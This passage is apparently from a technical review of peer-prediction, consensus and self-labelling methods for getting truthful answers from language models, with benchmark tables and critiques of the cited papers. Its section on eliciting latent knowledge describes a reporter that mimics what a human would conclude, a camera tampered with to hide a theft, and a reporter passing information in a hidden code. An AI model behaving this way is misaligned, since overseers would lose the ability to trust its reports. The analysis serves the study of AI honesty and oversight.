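Researchers have also used agreement and surprise to choose among models' existing answers and to label unlabeled training data. Most of these methods don't reward anyone, so their value depends on whether the chosen answers are correct. Researchers can measure this with questions whose answers they know but withhold from the method.

### Surprisingly likely answers

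Goel made an early attempt in 2023, with a single model. Each candidate answer r to a question q receives the score

τ(r, q) = P(r | q) / P(r | "?").

The method divides the probability that the model gives to an answer after the question by its probability after a bare question mark, and picks the answer with the highest ratio. The idea comes from the peer truth serum. Each place in the training text where an answer follows the question counts as one report, and the probability after the bare question mark serves as R, the general frequency of the answer. When asked which Dutch city houses the government, a model may favour Amsterdam because texts mention it so often. Dividing by the general frequency helps the correct answer, The Hague.

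Goel tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. Each has 3 to 25 candidate answers, of which a little under half are correct.

| Model | Most probable answer | Most probable per token | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 36% | 36% | 52% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 34% | 54% | 58% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 43% | 55% | 59% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 37% | 51% | 58% |

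The largest gain over choosing the most probable answer is 24 percentage points, for LLaMA-2 7B, but a per-token correction for length gains 20 points by itself. Long answers have low probabilities, and dividing by the answer's general probability also removes most of this penalty. Surprise may therefore account for only 4 to 7 points for the LLaMA models. Length doesn't explain the gain for GPT-2 XL, where the per-token correction made no difference.

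The method fails badly on some kinds of question. With LLaMA-2 13B, accuracy on tautologies such as "Are all real numbers real numbers?" fell from 86% to 29%. The false answer, that they are not, is improbable given the question but far more improbable without it. Accuracy on questions about misinformation fell from 100% to 17%. In several of the categories that got worse, the correct answer is often "I have no comment", which fits almost any question, so being given a particular question raises its probability only a little. Goel suggests requiring a minimum probability, but that threshold would need tuning.

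TruthfulQA also favours any method that avoids the obvious answer, because its compilers chose questions they expected models to get wrong. Goel therefore tried two benchmarks of everyday reasoning, COPA and StoryCloze. The ratio raised accuracy on StoryCloze by 5 to 9 points and changed it little on COPA. So the method does more than reverse the model's preferences, though these tests cover only multiple-choice questions and old models.

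### Peer elicitation games

In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) combine several models and reward them using peer prediction. A generator answers questions, and three discriminators judge whether each answer is correct. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct serves as both the generator and one of the discriminators, and the other two discriminators come from DeepSeek. All the models have about 7 billion parameters.

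The discriminators judge eight answers at a time. Each receives the determinant score against each of its two peers, and the method then adjusts its probability of giving each verdict v on each answer:

new π(v) ∝ old π(v) × exp(η × the slope of the payoff with respect to π(v)).

Each update makes a verdict more likely if doing so would raise the payoff. The constant η, set to 0.1 in the experiments, controls the size of each update. After ten updates, the discriminators' majority verdict determines which answers to accept. The generator is told to give either a correct or an incorrect answer, and it earns a reward if the majority verdict matches that instruction. This procedure does not change the language models' weights.

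Chen and colleagues use Kong's result that honesty is a dominant strategy under the determinant score, and prove two theorems about the updates. The first is that after T updates, a discriminator's regret (the gap between its total payoff and that of the best fixed strategy) is at most proportional to √T, so the average gap per update shrinks towards zero. The second is that the strategies converge to a unique, truthful equilibrium if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

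Both theorems assume that the payoff is concave (curves downwards) near the honest strategy, but the determinant payoff curves upwards. If a discriminator reports "correct" with probability a when it judges an answer correct and b when it doesn't, its expected payoff is proportional to (a − b)². The truthful equilibrium also isn't unique, since reversing every verdict is another equilibrium. A discriminator that starts mostly honest would still increase its payoff by becoming more honest, so the conclusion may hold near the starting point, but the proofs don't establish this. They also assume a step size that shrinks over many updates, whereas the experiments used ten updates with a fixed step size.

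The table gives the accuracy of the final majority vote. The baselines also use a majority vote over the same three models. One of these baselines is a game that rewards a generator and one discriminator for agreeing.

| Questions | Best baseline | Best discriminator alone | Peer elicitation, majority | DeepSeek-Qwen discriminator, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.6% | 90.4% | 91.8% | 70.5% → 91.7% |
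| ARC-Challenge | 78.0% | 82.9% | 87.0% | 57.2% → 86.2% |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 62.7% | 70.7% | 42.4% → 69.0% |
| GPQA | 18.1% | 17.4% | 22.5% | 15.2% → 20.1% |

ARC contains school science questions, MMLU covers many academic subjects, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions with four options each. Every method did worse than random guessing on GPQA. On the other three sets, the gain over the best baseline was 3 to 11 points, but the best discriminator on its own already beat every baseline. Giving two weaker models equal votes had lowered the baselines' accuracy.

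The last column suggests that most of the improvement comes from the model's peers, since a model whose weights stay the same can't learn 29 points' worth of school science in ten updates. The payoff formula shows how. Suppose that one of the two groups of answers used to compute the determinant score contains only answers A and B, and that a peer accepts A and rejects B. If the discriminator accepts them with probabilities p_A and p_B, the expected determinant for that group is p_A − p_B. As long as the other group's determinant is positive, the update raises p_A and lowers p_B, towards the peer's verdicts on the same two answers. Kong's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it is about agents who choose a report from their own signal alone, and here each update passes the peers' verdicts on an answer to the discriminator judging it.

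The accuracy gains therefore can't be credited to the incentive for honesty. Combining models explains at least a large part of them, and Chen and colleagues report no experiment that would isolate the rest, such as running the same updates with a plain reward for agreement or averaging the three models' probabilities. In eight published examples from ARC-Challenge, the updates corrected the majority's verdict twice and made it wrong once. In that case, two of the three discriminators initially rejected a wrong answer about cracks in the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa, but all three accepted it after the updates.

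Chen and colleagues also assume that the discriminators' judgements are independent given the correct answer, reasoning that each model runs separately, but separate models can still make the same mistakes.

### When models make the same mistakes

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether a crowd of models is more accurate than a single answer. They used five open models from the Gemma, GPT-oss and Qwen families, with 4 to 235 billion parameters. Each model answered every question 25 times at each of two randomness settings. They used other prompts to get each model's confidence and its forecast of how many language models would say yes.

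They compared five ways of combining the answers: a majority vote, the most confident answer, a vote weighted by confidence, a vote weighted by predicted popularity, and the surprisingly popular rule. They used questions with two possible answers: 35 from Humanity's Last Exam (a set of expert-level problems), 100 factual questions from BoolQ, 100 on common sense, and 100 about events after the models' training data ends.

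No rule was consistently better than taking a single answer. On the questions about later events, all of them did about as well as guessing. The table shows two of the rules applied to 25 answers from each model at the higher randomness setting:

| Model | Exam: single answer | Exam: majority | Exam: surprisingly popular | BoolQ: single answer | BoolQ: majority | BoolQ: surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
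| Gemma-3-4B | 27% | 29% | 29% | 61% | 61% | 60% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 10% | 12% | 11% | 74% | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 12% | 9% | 8% | 80% | 80% | 82% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28% | 25% | 23% | 75% | 77% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21% | 20% | 25% | 70% | 70% | 72% |

Some of these differences may be real. On BoolQ, the surprisingly popular rule beat a single answer for four of the five models, by 1 to 6 points. With 100 questions, each accuracy has a margin of error of 7 to 10 points, so the results rule out large gains but not small ones.

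The exam is close to a worst case for voting, because its compilers had kept questions that leading models of the time got wrong. All five models scored far below the 50% that guessing would give. Choosing the opposite of what the surprisingly popular rule recommended was right 80% of the time, but on the other sets the opposite answer was right only about half the time. A designer therefore couldn't know in advance whether to follow the rule or reverse it. (An appendix credits the rule with large gains on the exam, which contradicts the main results.)

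Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the failure to shared errors. They found little sign of the informed minority that the surprisingly popular rule relies on. The models predicted each other's answers much better than they judged whether an answer was correct. Asking the same model again added little, since raising the randomness setting changed the most common answer in only 2.9% of cases. Using different models didn't solve this either. When several models got a question wrong in the mathematics benchmark MATH, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

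Models agree even when a question has no right answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to pick A, B, C or D. They measured agreement beyond chance with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for none and 1 for perfect agreement. It was as high as 0.35 for some pairs of models. The researchers infer that the models share biases as well as knowledge. The models may also have reacted to something visible in the string, such as a capital C. Either way, a peer-prediction payment would reward the agreement. If two models with a kappa of 0.35 chose the four letters equally often, they would earn about 0.26 per string under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payments, compared with 0.08 for the honest reviewers who look for flaws.

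For mathematics and other reasoning problems, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports the opposite result. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate answers to each problem, and the consensus of several models selected one. On seven benchmarks, this was 0.5 to 20 points more accurate than choosing Qwen3-235B's most frequent answer. On AIME-24, a set of competition problems, the consensus was as accurate as a perfect selector choosing from the same candidates. The paper attributes the gain to models making different errors. A formula based on measured properties of the models predicted the consensus's accuracy to within about 3 points on average.

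The number of possible answers may explain part of the disagreement. Yes-or-no questions are in one respect the hardest case for polling, because any two models that are wrong must give the same wrong answer, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe them as the most favourable case. Suppose many models are each right 40% of the time, independently of one another. On a yes-or-no question, the majority will be wrong. If there are instead ten equally likely wrong answers, each gets about 6% of the votes and the correct answer wins with 40%. Errors were more scattered on AIME problems than on MATH. When a model's most frequent answer was wrong, the most common wrong answer made up 20% to 63% of all its wrong answers on AIME and 65% to 87% on MATH.

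Verdicts on a proof are closer to the yes-or-no case. When reviewers report only "flaw" or "no flaw", all those who wrongly report a flaw give the same answer. If they also had to name the faulty step, they could name different ones, so agreement on a flaw would be more informative unless the same harmless step misled them all.

Agreement may still be useful for deciding what to check. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues propose using predicted consensus to flag questions where models are likely to share a mistake, and then looking up evidence or asking a person. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, apparently a later version of the same work, also recommends treating agreement as a possible warning sign rather than proof.

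### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximisation looks for agreement between one model's answers to different questions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use it to label a set of examples without any human labels, and then fine-tune the same model on the result. They start from a pretrained model, one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. An example might be a question with a proposed answer, and its label is "true" or "false". A complete set of labels receives the score

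U = α × (the sum over all examples of ln P(label | example, all the other labelled examples)) − (the number of contradictions).

The first part, mutual predictability, is high if the model can infer each label from the others. The second part penalises pairs of labels that can't both be right, such as "true" for two different answers to the same sum. The constant α is between 20 and 50.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method searches step by step:

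1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, or returns to an earlier one, and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the rest.
3. It resolves any contradiction by choosing the consistent pair of labels with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount d, it keeps the change with probability exp(−d / T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.

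Accepting some bad changes early on helps the search escape a poor start. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately. In their tests, the method needed two to four steps per example.

The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models after fine-tuning on different labels. The tasks were to judge solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), to judge answers to TruthfulQA questions, to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses (Alpaca), and to guess which of two blog posts a man had written.

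| Task | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Internal coherence maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The reference labels are the correct answers, except on Alpaca, where each label comes from one human rater and the test uses the majority judgment of four. The method came within about a point of training on correct answers, and on Alpaca it did better than training on the single ratings. Five people who tried the blog task averaged 60%, so their labels would have been a poor guide to what the model could do.

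Wen and colleagues also trained a version of Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, as an assistant. They used the method to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on those labels, and then used it to train the assistant by reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant scored about the same as one whose reward model had learned from human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. Another Anthropic reward model gave these scores. When the reward models themselves were tested, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained on the method's labels. On two difficult parts of that test, the human-label model reached 66%, while most of the other models did little better than guessing.

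### What the search can't find

The methods of Qiu and colleagues also use mutual predictability, but they use one participant's answer to predict another's answer to the same question, whereas here a model's labels for other examples predict its label for a given example. There are no separate agents or payments here, and no theorem shows that honesty is the best strategy, because there are no strategies to compare.

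The score also doesn't measure correctness. Suppose a model can detect flaws in arguments only as well as one of the earlier reviewers. If the labels were correct, the model could often predict them only with probability 0.6 or 0.9, for an average log probability of −0.395 per argument. If the labels matched the model's own verdicts instead, it could learn this from the other examples and predict almost every label, for an average close to 0. The search would therefore select the model's own verdicts over the correct labels wherever the two differ. But labels that mark the longest fifth of the arguments as flawed, or every argument as sound, would also score close to 0.

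One test by Wen and colleagues fits this account. They added random errors to correct labels until the accuracy matched that of the labels from their search. Models did substantially worse with the randomly corrupted labels. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because the labels from the search, including the wrong ones, fit the model's understanding of the task.

Penalising contradictions rules out some of the false solutions. On Alpaca, the search almost always gave every example the same label unless the score penalised contradictions, but on TruthfulQA it rarely did so even without the penalty. A rule based on length contradicts itself no more than an honest one does, so avoiding it depends on how naturally the model connects the wording of the task with the intended concept.

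Wen and colleagues say that the method can't elicit a concept unless it is salient to the model. To demonstrate this, they built a test in which the better of two poems was always the one containing the word "sun". They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and its accuracy after the search was no better than chance. They conclude that people would still have to specify what they want and check that the model has interpreted it as intended.

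The original version also needs all the labelled examples to fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. So for the Claude experiment, Wen and colleagues split the data into parts. They fine-tuned a model on all but one part, used it to relabel the part left out, and repeated this for each part.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes a theory of why such methods work. It treats internal coherence maximisation, debate between models and repeated training on a model's own labels as ways of raising the joint probability of a model's answers. If a set of answers has a high joint probability under the pretrained model, the model can also describe it briefly. Preferring such a set is therefore a form of regularisation, the standard practice of favouring simple explanations to avoid fitting accidents in the data. The paper argues that a pretrained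 model is the best available guide to what counts as simple, because it has learned from the largest sample of text. On this account, the poem test fails because nothing in ordinary writing about good poetry makes the word "sun" a simple explanation of quality. A mistake that is common in that writing could count as simple, because the model learned from it.

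## Whether these rewards reach what a model believes

Even if training succeeds and every model honestly reports its signal, a reviewer that reports seeing a flaw is still wrong four times in ten. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that the signals in their method come from the model's belief, not from the correct answer. A reward can prevent an honest mistake only if closer reading would have prevented it. A model that learned a false claim from its training text may sincerely repeat it, however large the reward for honesty.

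Honest mistakes are still easier to deal with than lies. If five honest reviewers read the same argument and their errors are independent, the majority verdict is right 93% of the time, compared with 84% for one reviewer. Five reviewers who always say "no flaw" are right 80% of the time but never find a flaw. A developer may also want to know what the model believes, because a wrong answer that it believes needs a different fix from one it gives to please the user.

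### Errors that models share

The figure of 93% depends on independent errors, and language models tend to make the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
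|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Using models from different companies helps modestly, because sharing a developer raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. Higher accuracy raised it more. In the regression for Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about 74% for two that are each one standard deviation more accurate.

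Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would show. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes.

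Some of this agreement comes from questions with one wrong option that would tempt people too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Sampling one model repeatedly doesn't remove the problem. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers with three further samples from the same model. All three samples supported the mistake in four of nine audited errors by a DeepSeek model and two of eight by a Sonnet model. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found far more wrong consensus on GPQA than independent votes would produce if every question were equally hard.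 The paper doesn't establish whether biases in the training data cause the preference for a particular wrong answer.

The effect on payments can be large. Take two reviewers who catch 60% of flaws and raise false alarms on 10% of sound arguments, as before, but let their false alarms coincide. In one sound argument in ten, both mistake the same harmless step for a flaw. After a false alarm the peer is certain to agree, but after a real flaw it agrees only 60% of the time, so the misconception predicts the peer better than the fact does. Under correlated agreement, the expected payments are:

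| Situation | First reviewer's accuracy | Payment to each reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms are independent | 84% | 0.080 |
| Both share the misconception | 84% | 0.224 |
| Only the first reviewer learns that the step is harmless | 92% | 0.096 |
| Both learn that the step is harmless | 92% | 0.115 |

When both reviewers hold the misconception, the reward nearly triples, though neither reviewer is more accurate. A reviewer that corrects the mistake loses more than half its reward, even though it was honest before and after.

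One reply is that an LLM judge has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5-72B judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B to be right 67% of the time. But the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%.

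Another reply is that complete agreement on a mistake can be rare. *LLMs as a Jury* found that its panel was unanimous and actually wrong on only 4 of 198 science problems. In each case the models had applied the same convention or assumption, such as reporting an enthalpy per mole. This is some reason to trust unanimous verdicts, but peer prediction rewards any two models that share an error, whether or not the rest of the panel shares it.

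### Knowledge that no peer has

A model may also know something that its peers don't. That knowledge earns a reward only if it helps to predict what the peers will say.

Suppose one reviewer always knows whether an argument is flawed, while its peers have the usual 60% chance of reporting a flaw in a flawed argument and 10% in a sound one. If an expert knows how reliable this reviewer is, the reviewer's report improves the expert's prediction of a peer's report by 0.106 nats on average, almost four times the 0.028 from an ordinary reviewer's report. If the expert treats the reviewer as ordinary, the improvement is still 0.081. The report helps even though no peer shares the reviewer's certainty, because the peers' reports also depend on whether the argument is flawed. Qiu and colleagues' rolling-circle problem is an example.

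Now suppose the reviewer finds a rare kind of flaw, deep in a calculation, that no peer can detect. The peers report a flaw in such an argument only 10% of the time, just as they would if it were sound. Under correlated agreement, the reviewer expects a reward of 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 for reporting the flaw and 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 for denying it. Adding "deep flaw" as a separate answer would remove the penalty for honesty but would not make honesty more rewarding than denial. Peers say "no flaw" more often than usual about these arguments, so the mechanism would count "deep flaw" and "no flaw" as a match, and the reviewer would earn 0.1 for either answer.

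A developer would especially want to hear about the deep flaw, since nobody else can report it. Some evidence suggests that individual models know things a group overlooks. For 98.4% of the questions in the test on Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, although some of those answers must have been lucky guesses.

The best reply is that knowledge is rarely confined to one model. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones and found that the larger models gained most where the two had made different mistakes. This suggests that weaker peers can know things a strong model doesn't. Reporting a fact can have positive expected value if a peer's answers depend on it even slightly. But the incentive may be very small, and it disappears when only the strong model could have noticed the fact.

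### The latent-knowledge objection

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a model that has information its human supervisors lack. In the paper's example, an AI system guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan. Some plans involve tampering with the camera so that the diamond appears safe after a theft. A predictor that forecasts the faked picture correctly must in some sense represent the tampering. The developers therefore add a second part, the reporter, to answer questions about what is really happening, and train it on cases simple enough for people to label.

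This training could produce two different reporters. A direct translator answers from what the predictor has computed. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. The two give identical answers on every case that people label correctly, so their training loss on those cases is the same. If people label some cases wrongly, the human simulator fits the labels better.

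Comparing reporters with each other doesn't settle the matter, because human simulators also agree with one another. Suppose the camera shows a theft in 20% of cases, and in another 10% a theft takes place but the camera shows a safe diamond. A human simulator reports a theft in 20% of cases and a direct translator in 30%. Under correlated agreement, a reporter earns:

| Reporter | When its peer is a human simulator | When its peer is a direct translator |
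|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Direct translator | 0.28 | 0.42 |

Each strategy is the best response when all of a reporter's peers use it, so both are equilibria. In this example, translators earn more together than simulators do, and translation becomes the better strategy once about 22% of a reporter's peers are translators. But translators have this advantage because of how common the two answers are, not because they report the truth. If the camera showed a theft in 50% of cases, and hidden thefts still made up 10% of cases, two simulators would earn 0.50 each and two translators 0.48. Adding people to the peers would make translation less rewarding, because people give the same answers as the human simulator.

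A competition that followed the report produced closely related proposals to reward a reporter when its answers help another AI with some task, most often guessing the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that several of the 32 prizes, awarded from 197 proposals, went to proposals of this kind. The answers have to predict something that depends on the hidden theft, instead of other reporters' answers, so a direct translator could have an advantage over a human simulator even if all the other reporters were simulators.

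The Alignment Research Center thinks this is most plausible when the other AI has limited computing power, which resembles Qiu and colleagues' good results with weak experts. It also warns that the scheme could fail if a reporter passed on information in a code, through its choice of words or through arbitrary answers to questions that people can't settle. Removing the wording and requiring consistent answers would block simple codes, but a more sophisticated reporter could still hide information in details that the camera doesn't determine, while describing a world that seems possible to a person. The organisation awarded prizes despite this objection because the objection also relies on the pessimistic assumption that such a code would be easy enough to compute.

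*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that if feedback depends only on an agent's behaviour, no training strategy based on that feedback is guaranteed to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect during training. Peer-prediction rewards depend only on what models report, so the theorem appears to apply to them.

However, certainty is a demanding standard, and the theorem doesn't imply that honest agents are unlikely. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy cases would answer hard ones honestly, because translating the predictor's existing knowledge may be the most natural way to answer. They reject the strategy because they want one that works in the worst case. A model also may well not learn to exploit every mistake in its reward. Training strengthens whatever computation produced the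 rewarded answers, so if that computation was direct translation, an imperfect reward may keep strengthening it.

### Learning instead of equilibrium

Qiu and colleagues argue that training on peer-prediction scores gives models an incentive to converge on honest and informative answers. But even if a truthful equilibrium exists, agents that start elsewhere may not become honest.

*Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) studies this question for two agents scored over many rounds by a version of Dasgupta and Ghosh's payments. In each round, an agent can report its signal, report the opposite, or give one of two fixed answers regardless of its signal. The penalty for chance agreement compares the agent's report with the peer's report from the previous round.

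They first show that agents need not become honest even if each agent's average regret shrinks towards zero, because the agents can meet that condition by following a sequence of answers agreed in advance and ignoring their signals.

Feng and colleagues prove the positive result for two agents that choose options according to what each option would have earned so far. With probability 1, such agents will eventually both be honest or both reverse every answer. One such method picks option i with probability proportional to exp(βRᵢ), where Rᵢ is the option's accumulated payoff and β is a positive constant.

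This is because a constant answer can't accumulate a payoff. If an agent always says "flaw", each match with the peer counts for it in one round and against it in the next, so its total stays between −1 and 1. The totals for honesty and reversal add up to zero, so at any time at least one of them is not negative. If one agent is honest while the other reverses its answers, both lose until one of them changes. Once both have done well with the same option, they choose it more often, which raises its payoff further.

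The theorem doesn't apply to the two reviewers. It requires every kind of agreement to be more common than every kind of disagreement, but both reviewers see a flaw in 8% of arguments, and the first alone sees one in another 12%. This condition can easily fail when findings are rare. After a reader found an error in the original proof, the revised paper added another condition, on how quickly agents stop exploring. Feng and colleagues state that their simulations don't verify the theorem. The program drew signals that violated the agreement condition, and the measure of convergence also counted agents that had settled on the same constant answer.

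Training a language model differs from this setting in more basic ways. The agents in the theorem know what all four options would have earned, whereas a training step uses only the answers that the model produced. The agents' signals also stay the same whatever the agents earn, but an update to a language model can change the reasoning that leads to an answer, and so change the signal itself. A model rewarded for repeating a popular mistake might at first misreport what it believes and later reason its way to the mistake.

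When all the respondents are copies of one model, every update changes an agent and its peers together. Under correlated agreement, each copy then expects to earn

0.08 × (a − b)²,

where a and b are again the probabilities of reporting a flaw after seeing one and after seeing none. A model with a = 0.5 and b = 0.4 would earn only 0.0008, a hundredth of what an honest one earns, so the push towards honesty would be weak at first. If a equals b there is no push at all.

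Copies can also drift together into a habit that no single agent would adopt. An agent that followed the earlier cue, reporting a flaw in the longest fifth of the arguments, would earn nothing among honest peers. But suppose a share c of one model's responses follow the cue and the rest are honest. A response that follows the cue then earns 0.32c on average, and an honest one earns 0.08(1 − c). Following the cue earns more once c is above 20%, and from then on each update that makes it more common also raises its average reward. The outcome of training therefore depends on the model's initial habits, which is one reason why Mytsyk and colleagues' results about expected rewards don't prove that training converges on honesty.

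A designer can reduce this risk by drawing most of the peers from other models that are not updated during training. If at least 80% of each response's peers were honest models of this kind, following the cue could never earn a higher reward than honesty, however often the model being trained did so. The designer would need some reason to trust those peers, and the reward would still favour any mistakes they share with the model.
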